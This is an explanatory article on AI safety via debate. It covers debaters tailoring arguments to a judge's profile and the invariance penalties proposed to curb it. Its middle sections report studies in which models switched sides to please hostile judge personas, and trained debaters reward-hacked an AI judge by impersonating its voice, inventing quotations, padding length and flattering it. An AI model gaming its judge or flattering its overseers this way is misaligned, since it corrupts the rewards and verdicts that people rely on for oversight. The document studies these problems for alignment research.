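# Penalties that discourage AI debaters from varying their arguments by judge

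## Why would a debater argue differently for different judges?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge's choice of winner determines the reward used to train the debaters. Supporters expect lies to be harder to defend than to expose. If they are right, training debaters to win would mostly train them to tell the truth.

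A debater would argue differently for different judges because different arguments win with them. If it knows a judge's politics, profession or values, it can pick arguments that suit that judge, and some of those will win for reasons unrelated to the answer. Tailoring is any change in a debater's output caused by its information about the judge. Some tailoring helps, such as defining a medical term for a lay judge but not for a doctor, and some amounts to flattery.

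Two remedies target harmful tailoring. An invariance penalty is a term in the training objective that lowers a debater's score as its arguments for different judges become less alike. The other remedy requires debaters to fix their arguments before anyone assigns the judge. Both have drawbacks, so it matters how strong the incentive to tailor is, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### How debate and consultancy work

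OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) presented the method with a comparison to the courtroom. Jurors cannot do the experts' work, but they can listen to two expert witnesses and decide which has the better case. Suppose someone asks for the best place to go on vacation and one debater answers Alaska. It is hard to tell whether that is right. The second debater proposes Bali, which is warmer; the first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time; the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A vague question has shrunk to one about passport processing, which a judge can settle. (The example also turns on a fact about the person asking, a first hint that a debater with no information about its audience would sometimes argue worse.)

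In OpenAI's first test of debate, the judge was an image classifier that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. When both had to declare their digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. OpenAI warns that human judges may do worse, because they may be biased and "will believe whatever they want to believe".

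Later experiments use written arguments over several rounds. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round without seeing what the other is writing. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's argument before answering. The judge then reads the transcript and chooses a side. To train debaters on the verdicts, an experimenter can ask an AI judge to vote several times and reward each debater with its share of the votes. If six of eight votes go to one debater, it gets a reward of 0.75 and its opponent gets 0.25.

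Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge questions it, but no opponent argues back. The comparison is meant to find out what the opponent contributes. This matters for tailoring because an opponent might call out an argument that merely panders to the judge.

### What a debater gains from knowing its judge

A judge profile is the information a debater has about the judge, such as expertise, politics or values. The debater may read it in the prompt ("the judge is a retired nurse who distrusts large companies") or infer it from the judge's questions.

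A debater that knows the judge's profile can win more often by choosing its argument to suit the judge. Suppose two debaters argue over whether a town should build a nuclear plant, and the judge is equally likely to be an economist or a conservationist. An argument about cost wins 70% of the time with the economist and 40% with the conservationist, an average of 55%. An argument about emissions wins 50% and 65%, an average of 57.5%. Without the profile, a debater does best by always using the emissions argument, which wins 57.5% of its debates. A debater with the profile can use the cost argument for the economist and the emissions argument for the conservationist, and win 67.5%.

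The general statement is short. Write w(a, j) for the chance that argument a wins with judge j. Then

average over j of [max over a of w(a, j)] ≥ max over a of [average over j of w(a, j)].

The left side is the best a debater can do with the judge's profile, and the right side is the best it can do without it. The two are equal only if a single argument is best for every judge. The inequality holds whether or not the debater is arguing for the correct answer, so both debaters gain from the profile in the same way. A debater can learn to tailor its arguments without intending to flatter, because the reward is higher when the argument fits the judge and training reinforces whatever earned the reward.

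The opponent usually has the same profile of the judge and can tailor its arguments too. If both debaters do this equally well, win rates return to even, but both sides have drifted toward what the judge likes to hear. The opponent can also attack the pandering directly. This should work well against a false claim that pleases the judge, but less well against a selection of true points, because the opponent has nothing false to refute and can only object to the emphasis.

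An invariance penalty compares a debater's outputs on counterfactual pairs. Each pair is two copies of the same debate prompt, with the same question, assigned side and transcript so far, but different judge profiles. Language models answer the same prompt somewhat differently from one run to the next, so a single run of each copy is weak evidence of tailoring to the judge. If each copy is run several times, any difference between the copies beyond the normal run-to-run difference is tailoring.

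### Debaters that change sides to suit the judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, came close to running this comparison. They began with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with some contested matters of opinion such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most frequent answer as its prior view. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any question on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

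For each question, the researchers wrote a judge persona that clashed with the model's prior view. For example, one model had put doing one's duty above retribution, so its judge was a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. The prompt told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and asked which side it would like to defend. As a control, they also asked without describing the judge.

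When the prompt included the hostile persona, the models frequently abandoned their prior view and chose the side the persona would favor. They rarely did so without a persona, and the difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Having an opponent made no consistent difference. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where nobody argued against them, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

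This is good evidence that current models use a judge profile without being trained to, at least when the prompt tells them to persuade. It is weaker evidence about debate as a training method, because Carro and colleagues trained no models and measured which side a model chose. In most debate training the experimenter assigns the sides, so a debater could tailor only the content and wording of its argument. They also compared a hostile persona only with no persona, so it is unclear how much models would have switched sides for a persona irrelevant to the question.

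The other difficulty is the judge, a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers told to stay objective instead of playing the persona. A debater that switched sides was therefore appealing to views the actual judge had not been told to adopt. Switching may even have made it less persuasive, since all four models earned higher persuasiveness ratings when they defended their prior view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge, also a language model, leaned the same way as the debaters before anyone argued. Their figures give this some support. Across repeated contests on the same question with different debaters, the judge picked the same side 77.7% of the time in consultancy, 85.9% in sequential debate and 84.5% in simultaneous debate. If a judge's prior view decides that many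 contests, knowing its real view rather than a fictional one could help a debater a lot.

### What training against a judge teaches

The clearest study of debaters under training is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). It examines reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. They chose mathematics because they could check the answers and see when the judge was wrong, but they did not use those answers to set the reward.

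In the baseline, one model (the researchers call it Alice) wrote a solution to a math problem and the judge decided whether it was correct. Alice's reward for convincing the judge kept rising while the accuracy of her solutions peaked and then fell, which is a typical sign of reward hacking. She wrote comments in the judge's voice, used authoritative language and claimed that problems were flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions impersonated the judge, and by 60% almost all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

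Adding an opponent kept the judge's verdicts in line with the truth for much longer. In the debate version, a second player, Bob, critiqued Alice's solution and earned whatever share of the judge's votes she didn't. Accuracy held near its peak instead of collapsing, and the peak rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model that Kenton and colleagues trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. They consider the stability more important than the small gain at the peak, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop the training.

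Bob also hacked the judge in early experiments without a word limit, where his critiques kept getting longer and he won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words and a penalty proportional to the excess. Even then Bob nitpicked, and at 150 words he turned to bold type and emphatic language. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning step, Bob made up quotations and the judge often accepted them. They concluded that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless some rule restrains the debaters.

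In this experiment, one version of Bob's prompt told him to act as an honest broker, confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws. Another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, both produced the same adversarial Bob. An instruction to ignore the judge's profile would presumably also fail if debaters were rewarded for using it, which is a reason to put the remedy for tailoring in the reward or in the rules of the debate. The word limit penalized one feature of the argument and worked as intended, but Kenton and colleagues say that it keeps the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth. An invariance penalty would restrict debaters in a comparable way.

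The experiment had one judge and no judge profiles, so it involved no tailoring in the strict sense. Alice learned the weaknesses of a single judge, and that knowledge is stored in her parameters regardless of the prompt. With varied judges and a profile for each, the same pressure would favor learning which weakness goes with which profile. This is an extrapolation from mathematics, which may be a poor guide because two judges with different values should still agree on a sum. Kenton and colleagues expect questions without a checkable answer to be harder, because an AI judge may struggle to tell sycophantic or merely plausible arguments from sound ones.

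It also matters which debater tailors its arguments. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they would deploy only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They accept that Bob may lie, as long as Alice ends up correct and well-behaved. On that view, Bob's flattery of the judge does harm only by distorting verdicts, whereas a habit of flattery in Alice would reach users directly.

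### How much personal information adds to persuasion

If tailoring arguments to the judge barely improves a debater's chances of winning, the incentive to do it is weak, and a penalty may do more harm than good. The closest measurements come from experiments in which an AI tries to change a person's opinion, with or without information about that person.

Some early results suggested that personalization has a large effect. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT wrote messages matched to recipients' psychological traits. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. In the most often cited study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes on topics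 such as school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than participants who debated a person without it.

The 81.2% figure compares an AI that has a profile with a human who has none, so it mixes the effect of the profile with the effect of being GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the effect of tailoring. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that difference as significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026 they withdrew the claim in *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which attributed it to a calculation error and gave the correct value as P = 0.07. The estimate is still large, at 48.7% higher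 odds with the profile, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. With about 150 debates in each of the two conditions, the study was too small to show whether the profile had an effect.

Larger experiments found little benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader's personal attributes were no more persuasive than messages it wrote for everyone, however many attributes they used. Both kinds of message were persuasive. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Teeny and Matz replied that people may not care much about their own demographic categories, and that personality or moral values would make better targets. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny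 and Matz*, agreed that their result did not rule this out and might be a lower bound for later models. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate of how much personalization adds to persuasion, based on conversations between 19 language models and 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. In one version of personalization, the model received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Another used models fine-tuned on conversations with that information plus nine personal details. In the third, which is the closest to a debater that trains on verdicts from known judges, a second model learned to predict from the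 personal data which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade the person most, and the system sent that reply. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points of opinion change on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method in any of the experiments added more than one point. A prompt that told the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic prompt, about five times as much.

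Results from 2026 have not settled the dispute, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) still describes the findings on personalization as conflicting. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones in both. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot its users' heart-rate and pupil data without telling them. Users rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than a chatbot without the data. However, the study had only 24 participants, and the chatbot with the data also had instructions to adapt its tone. The study is mainly useful as an example of a profile that isn't a written description.

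The largest recent gain for tailoring involved AI audiences. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), ten models tried to persuade simulated people, played by another language model from written profiles. When the persuading model could read the profile, its score for changing the simulated person's mind rose by 18.24% on average, and all ten models improved. An AI also assigned the scores. When Han and colleagues checked the simulated people against real ones, the scores correlated at only about 0.45 to 0.5, and the check involved just five annotators. This is a serious weakness for predicting human voters, but it may matter less for debate training, where the judge is often a language model too. An AI judge with a profile in its prompt may follow it more literally than a person follows their demographic category.

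These results may not carry over directly to debate. The experiments measure how far one person's opinion moves after a conversation with one AI, while a debate judge chooses between two sides that are both trying to win. A shift of 0.43 points would hardly matter to a political campaign, but reinforcement learning can build on a small advantage if it is consistent, as Alice's impersonations suggest. None of the persuasion studies trained a model that way against individual people, though. Word limits may also affect how much tailoring helps. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) traced the AI's advantage over champion debaters largely to the amount of information it could deliver. When they held it to human message lengths and typing speeds, its lead over debaters who had practiced against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. A debater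 with 150 words cannot win by delivering more information, so it has to choose which few points to make. Knowing the judge ought to help most with that choice, though nobody seems to have tested it.

I think debaters gain little from tailoring their arguments to human judges whom they know only by demographic category. I think they gain more with AI judges and on questions of value where the judge already leans one way, but I am much less confident of this. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters with an invariance penalty, so the evidence on whether one would work comes from related methods that train models to ignore cues in their prompts.

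## How is a penalty for varying arguments by judge defined and computed?

The objective for training a debater with an invariance penalty can be written in one line. Choosing how to measure the difference between two arguments is harder, because a measure that ignores harmless rewording may also ignore some tailoring to the judge.

### The objective

Take one question, one assigned side and one transcript so far, and suppose the judge could be either of two people, L or R. Since a debater's arguments vary from run to run, write π_L(a) for the chance that it writes argument a when its prompt describes judge L, and π_R(a) for the chance when its prompt describes judge R. As before, w(a, j) is the chance that argument a wins with judge j. The debater's expected win rate with judge L is

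W(L) = sum over a of π_L(a) × w(a, L)

and W(R) has the same form. If the two judges are equally likely, the trainer wants the debater to maximize

score = ½ [W(L) + W(R)] − λ × D(π_L, π_R)

averaged over all the questions in training. D is a divergence, a number that is zero when the debater treats both judges alike and grows as its arguments for them separate. The penalty weight λ is the price of one unit of divergence, paid in win rate. At λ = 0 this is ordinary debate training. With more than two judge profiles, the trainer can draw a fresh pair for each question.

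One standard choice for D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each set of probabilities with M, the average of the two:

D_JS(π_L, π_R) = ½ KL(π_L ‖ M) + ½ KL(π_R ‖ M), where M = ½ (π_L + π_R)

KL(P ‖ M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P(a)/M(a)) over arguments a drawn from P. With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average information, in bits, that one of the debater's arguments gives about whether it was written for L or for R. It ranges from 0, when the arguments reveal nothing about the judge, to 1, when they always identify the judge.

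### An example with two judges

Suppose the debater has three arguments available. Argument a wins 70% of the time with judge L and 40% with judge R. Argument b wins 40% of the time with L and 70% with R. Argument c is neutral and wins 60% of the time with both.

Without a penalty, the debater writes a for L and b for R and wins 0.70 of its debates. This tailoring gains 0.10 over the neutral argument and costs a full bit of divergence, so λ = 0.10 looks like the point where it stops paying. It isn't, because the debater can tailor most of the time and write the "wrong" argument now and then. If it writes the judge's preferred argument with probability p and the other judge's with probability 1 − p, its win rate is 0.40 + 0.30p. The divergence is 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) is the entropy of the choice. The score is highest when

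p / (1 − p) = 2^(0.30/λ)

At λ = 0.10 the right side is 2³ = 8, so the debater matches the argument to the judge 8 times in 9. Its win rate falls only from 0.700 to 0.667, while the divergence falls by about half, from 1 bit to 0.497 bits. Its score is 0.617, compared with 0.600 for either full tailoring or the neutral argument.

| λ | Chance of writing the judge's preferred argument | Win rate | Divergence (bits) | Score |
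|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 0.695 | 0.885 | 0.651 |
| 0.10 | 88.9% | 0.667 | 0.497 | 0.617 |
| 0.14 | 81.5% | 0.645 | 0.310 | 0.601 |
| 0.15 | 0% (always writes c) | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |

The neutral argument, c, becomes the best choice only when λ exceeds about 0.144. At that point, the debater switches from matching its argument to the judge 81% of the time to always writing c. The switch is abrupt because mixing in some neutral arguments reduces the gain from tailoring and the divergence in the same proportion, so a partial mix is never better than both extremes.

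The threshold depends heavily on how good the neutral argument is. If c had a win rate of 0.65 with both judges, a λ of about 0.051 would be enough. If its win rate were only 0.55, no λ would eliminate tailoring, because a coin flip between a and b also wins 0.55 of the time. Biasing the coin slightly toward the argument the judge prefers raises the win rate in proportion to the bias, while the divergence grows only with the square of the bias. A single λ for a whole training run will therefore suppress tailoring on questions that have a strong argument for everyone, but leave some on questions where each side has only partisan arguments, which are probably the questions of value where tailoring is most worrying.

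### Where the idea comes from

The penalty descends from research on fairness in automated decisions. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that an algorithm treats someone fairly if its prediction would have the same probabilities in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. Write A for the protected attribute (race, for example), X for the other observed facts, U for unobserved background facts and Ŷ for the prediction. The condition, for every outcome y and every other value a′ of the attribute, is

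P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means setting the attribute to a value and letting everything it influences change as well. Deleting the attribute from the data is not enough to satisfy the condition, as Kusner and colleagues show with an example. An insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so they pay more even though the insurer never looked at race. In debate, deleting the judge profile from the prompt could fail in the same way, since the judge's questions may reveal the same information.

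If the judge's profile is in the prompt, a trainer can find out what the debater would have argued to a different judge by changing that line and running the debater again. If the debater infers the profile from the judge's questions, the trainer has to write the questions that the other judge would have asked. Kusner and colleagues had a harder problem than changing a line of a prompt. They needed a causal model of the world to work out the counterfactual, because nobody can rerun a person's life with a different race.

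Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the condition into a penalty on text classifiers. Their starting point was a model for detecting toxic comments that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They swapped identity words to create a counterfactual x′ for each comment x and trained the classifier to minimize

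sum over x of J(f(x), y) + λ × sum over x of the average over x′ of |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the ordinary classification error, y is the correct label, and g(x) is the classifier's raw score before it becomes the probability f(x). To save computation, Garg and colleagues sampled one counterfactual per comment at each step. The debate objective has the same form, with win rate in place of accuracy. Their method also lets a designer leave out pairs that should be treated differently, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". A debate designer would similarly have to choose which variation to permit.

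*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the general definition of counterfactual invariance. Let Z be anything that should not affect a prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been with Z set to z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values. Veitch and colleagues studied the case where nobody can generate the counterfactual inputs, so they penalized statistical signs in ordinary data that predictions depend on Z. They found that the right penalty depends on the causal structure of the data. In some datasets the predictions should have the same distribution for every value of Z, while in others this should hold only among examples with the same true label. The wrong penalty may fail to produce invariance or may discard useful information.

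A debate trainer could make the same mistake. Suppose doctors mostly judge medical questions and engineers mostly judge questions about bridges. A penalty that compared all the arguments made to doctors with all those made to engineers would punish the debater for differences in subject. Counterfactual pairs avoid this because both arguments in a pair address the same question.

Veitch and colleagues also warn that equal distributions are a weaker condition than invariance. A debater might use the cost argument with economists on one question and with conservationists on the next. Pooled over both questions, each kind of judge hears about cost equally often, even though the debater tailored its argument both times. The penalty therefore has to compare distributions separately for each question. Within a question, comparing distributions makes sense for a language model, because even two runs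 of the same prompt would fail a test of exact equality.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to open-ended text in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model on pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. Their four training objectives are the closest published templates for a debate penalty, although their experiments had no debaters and the irrelevant detail was about a person in the request, such as the user, rather than a judge.

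### The training loop

An invariance penalty could fit into the debate training that Kenton and colleagues ran, with eight votes per argument. They had one model play both debaters under different prompts. At each step they picked a turn at random, kept the earlier turns fixed and sampled several responses for that turn. A counterfactual pair requires nearly the same setup, because the two copies of a prompt must share the same transcript.

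1. The trainer samples a question, assigns a side and picks the turn to train.
2. The trainer builds a counterfactual pair, with judge L described in one copy of the prompt and judge R in the other.
3. The debater writes a group of arguments for each copy.
4. Judge L votes on the arguments written for L, and judge R votes on those written for R, which sets the rewards. Some versions of the penalty also need judge L's votes on the arguments for R, and the reverse.
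5. The trainer measures the divergence between the two groups and works out how much each argument contributed to it.
6. The trainer subtracts λ times that contribution from the argument's reward, updates the debater and starts again with a new question.

The group in step 3 has to be large enough to separate tailoring from chance. Demir and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt. Imran, Gupta and colleagues sampled 128 in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which trained models to resist misleading hints in their prompts. Even with 16 per judge, a single question requires 32 arguments and, at eight votes each, 256 votes. Showing every argument to both judges doubles the votes to 512.

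Judges L and R must also behave as their profiles describe. With an objective judge like the one Carro and colleagues used, tailoring would often not increase a debater's reward, so the trainer would learn little about whether the penalty reduces tailoring.

The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' setup reason privately before they write the visible argument. The judge never reads that reasoning, so it makes sense to measure only the visible argument. The debaters' rewards would no longer always add up to one, because the penalty would reduce each debater's reward according to its own divergence. Two debaters that tailor equally well would both be worse off than if neither did, though each might still gain by tailoring alone if λ is small.

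### Matching the wording

Step 5 leaves open what to compare. The most direct option is the wording, which Demir and colleagues call Response Matching. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. For a response y, let q_t be the model's distribution for token t under prompt x, and let q′_t be its distribution for the same position, after the same preceding tokens, under the counterfactual prompt x′. Response Matching minimizes

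L_match = L_GRPO + λ_JSD × average over y of [ (1/|y|) × sum over t of D_JS(q_t, q′_t) ]

where |y| is the length of the response. L_GRPO is the ordinary training loss of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Demir and colleagues set λ_JSD to 0.1.

Averaging over tokens makes this penalty much lighter than the whole-argument divergence in the example with a, b and c. Suppose arguments a and b are each 150 tokens long and start with different words, and each, once started, continues the same way for either judge. The full bit of divergence then falls on the first token, because after an opening about cost both versions of the prompt lead to more about cost. Averaged over 150 tokens, that is about 0.007 bits. At λ = 0.10, the penalty for full tailoring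 would be equivalent to 0.0007 in win rate instead of 0.10. To keep the same deterrent, a designer would have to sum over the tokens or multiply λ by 150.

Response Matching needs no extra votes from the judges, and the trainer can adjust the model's probabilities directly without waiting for it to produce a different argument. However, it also penalizes differences that don't matter, such as a different name or pronoun. It would penalize a debater for defining a term for a lay judge just as it would for flattery.

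Imran and colleagues describe two older kinds of consistency training that are similarly strict. Both start from a reference prompt x₀ without the irrelevant cue and a frozen copy of the model from before training. In bias-augmented consistency training, the frozen copy answers x₀, and the trainer then teaches the model to give that answer, y, to the versions with the cue:

L_BCT = − sum over x ≠ x₀ of log π(y | x)

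Activation consistency training matches the model's internal activations instead of its words. With h(x) for the activations on prompt x and h₀(x₀) for the frozen copy's activations on the reference prompt, it minimizes

L_ACT = sum over x ≠ x₀ of the average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x₀)‖²

where the average runs over the model's layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

For a debater, x₀ could be the prompt with no judge profile. But debate training is supposed to improve the debater's arguments, and because the frozen copy supplies the target, these losses would keep pulling the debater back to the arguments it wrote before training. A trainer could refresh the frozen copy periodically, but the debater would then imitate any bad habits it had picked up in the meantime.

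### Matching claims, evidence and outcomes

A looser comparison ignores the wording and looks at what the argument contains. Demir and colleagues formalize this with a function H(Y) that extracts the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone from a response Y. Invariance then means that

P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′) for every h

They did not train on this condition, because H has no general form for open-ended text. H is easier to define for debate because the question is fixed and the arguments are short. A designer could list the main claims in advance or ask another model to record which claims and quotations each argument uses.

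Once a checker can answer yes or no to "does this argument mention cost?", the method that Imran and colleagues call Rate Matching Consistency Training can turn the answers into rewards. Let T(x, y) be 1 if response y to prompt x has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. With N sampled responses, the rate of the trait under prompt x is

p_x = (1/N) × sum over i of T(x, y_i)

The trainer chooses one or more reference prompts and combines their rates, for example by averaging, into a target rate p_ref. Each response to any other prompt then earns

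reward = − (p_x − p_ref) × (T(x, y_i) − p_x)

Suppose a debater mentions cost in 40% of its arguments for an economist and in 5% of those it writes with no profile, which serve as the reference. An argument for the economist then gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21 if it mentions cost and −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14 if it doesn't. These rewards average zero across the arguments for the economist, so they push down the share that mention cost without changing the average reward. They shrink toward zero as the two rates converge.

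The method extends to traits with several values. If each argument has one of K main claims, the trainer applies the same reward to each claim and sums the results, which minimizes half the sum of squared differences between the rates. For a continuous trait, such as how emotional the argument is, the trainer can apply the reward at every threshold to match the whole distribution, not only its average.

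In some versions of debate, the trait could be the debater's answer. Kenton and colleagues, for example, let one debater choose which answer to defend. Its probability of choosing each answer should not depend on who is judging. The answer is probably the least controversial trait to match across judges, since the correct answer to a factual question doesn't change with the judge. When the trainer assigns the sides, the answer is already fixed, so claims and evidence are the natural traits to match.

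The choice of reference matters more in debate than it did for Imran and colleagues, who always had a clean prompt without the misleading hint. A trainer with no such prompt can use every judge profile as a reference and pull all the rates toward their average. For a trait like complimenting the judge, the lowest rate would be a better target, which the method also allows.

Matching rates does not guarantee that they match at a good level. A debater that flatters every judge equally satisfies the penalty perfectly. Imran and colleagues propose an anchor reward that holds each reference rate near p_x⁽⁰⁾, its value before training:

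anchor reward = − (p_x − p_x⁽⁰⁾) × (T(x, y_i) − p_x)

They left the anchor switched off because nothing in their task pushed the reference rate in a harmful direction. Debate training would push it that way, because the debater also earns votes on the no-profile prompt and can learn to please judges in general. But anchoring every claim would stop the debater from learning better arguments, so it seems wise to anchor only traits that are bad in themselves.

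### Matching rewards

The remaining option compares how well the arguments do with the judges. It doesn't require listing the claims or deciding what counts as a paraphrase, and in a debate the votes already exist. Demir and colleagues developed three objectives of this kind for a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score responses. The score of response y under prompt x is r(x, y). In debate, r(x, y) would be the share of votes that argument y wins with the judge described in prompt x.

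Reward Symmetrization scores every response under both prompts and averages the results:

r_pair = ½ [ r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y)) ]

Here τ is a set of word-swapping rules that makes the response fit the other prompt, for instance by changing "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". In the example with two judges, arguments a and b would each earn ½ (0.70 + 0.40) = 0.55 whichever judge the prompt described, while the neutral argument c would earn 0.60. The neutral argument therefore scores higher without any λ to tune. A debater would have the same payoff if it had to choose an argument before learning which judge it would face.

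Averaging scores across judges removes the gain from tailoring but doesn't penalize it. If c did not exist, a and b would tie at 0.55, and a debater that already wrote a for L and b for R would have no reason to stop. Averaging also doesn't favor arguments that both judges find equally convincing. Demir and colleagues point out that a response that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, which beats a response that scores 5 under both.

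Reward Expectation Matching does charge for a gap. Let μ be the average reward of the responses to x, scored under x, and μ′ the average reward of the responses to x′, scored under x′. The objective adds the loss

L_exp = ½ (μ − μ′)²

GRPO learns from a reward for each response, so Demir and colleagues work out how much each response contributes to the gap. In debate terms, let s_i be the ordinary GRPO reward of argument i written for judge L, and r_i its share of L's votes. Let m_L be the average share of the other arguments in its group, and m_R the average for the arguments written for R, as judged by R. The adjusted reward is

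s_i − α (m_L − m_R)(r_i − m_L)

For arguments written for R, the correction has the opposite sign. If the debater does better with L than with R, the correction lowers the reward for the debater's strongest arguments for L and raises the reward for its strongest arguments for R. The constant α plays the same role as λ, and Demir and colleagues set it to 0.1. They leave argument i out of m_L so that its own score can't affect the gap used to compute its correction. The formula is the rate-matching reward of Imran and colleagues, with vote share in place of a yes-or-no trait.

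This objective doesn't penalize tailoring at all in the two-judge example. A debater that always writes a for L and b for R has a win rate of 0.70 with both judges, so the gap and the penalty are both zero. The objective only requires equal average win rates, which this debater achieves by tailoring its arguments perfectly.

A penalty on the raw gap can also punish a debater that doesn't tailor its arguments. Judge R may be inclined against the debater's side, so the same argument wins less often with R. Demir and colleagues found a similar problem in their reward model. They gave it identical responses under prompts that differed only in race or gender, and it scored them about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt described a white person or a man. A penalty on the raw gap would count that difference against the language model.

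In Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, the two groups of responses meet under the same prompt:

L = ½ ( average of r(x, y) − average of r(x, τ(y′)) )² + ½ ( average of r(x′, y′) − average of r(x′, τ(y)) )²

where y stands for responses to x and y′ for responses to x′. For debate, this means that judge L reads the arguments written for L and the arguments written for R, and so does judge R. Any general leaning of judge L affects both groups equally and cancels out. In the example, L votes for a 0.70 of the time and for b 0.40, a gap of 0.30, and R's votes show the same gap in reverse. The gap is the debater's own-judge advantage, and for the neutral argument it is zero.

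The adjusted reward now has two corrections. Write m_XY for the average vote share of arguments written for judge X when judge Y reads them, and t_i for argument i's vote share with R. An argument written for L then earns

s_i + α [ − (m_LL − m_RL)(r_i − m_LL) + (m_RR − m_LR)(t_i − m_LR) ]

again leaving argument i out of the averages for its own group. When the arguments for L have an advantage with L, this formula lowers the reward for winning L's votes and raises it for winning R's. Suppose the debater writes its judge's favorite half the time and c the other half. In a large group, the correction for an argument a written for L is −0.15 × 0.05 + 0.15 × (−0.10) = −0.0225, times α. For c it is +0.0225, times α, so the debater shifts toward the neutral argument.

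The correction shrinks with the gap, so it weakens as tailoring becomes rarer. If the trainer subtracted λ times this squared loss from the average win rate in the example, the debater would tailor fully for any λ up to 5/9. Above that, it would tailor a fraction 5/(9λ) of the time, which is 56% at λ = 1 and still 6% at λ = 10, and write c otherwise. If the trainer instead penalized the size of the gap itself, as Garg and colleagues did with their classifier scores, the debater would always write c once λ exceeded 1/3.

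Transformed Reward Expectation Matching and rate matching correct the debater only when the arguments within a group vary. If all 16 arguments for L are a, each equals the group's average and every correction is zero, however large the gap. A debater that already tailors every argument to its judge would get no signal to change, so the trainer would need to apply the penalty from early in training or prompt the debater to try other arguments.

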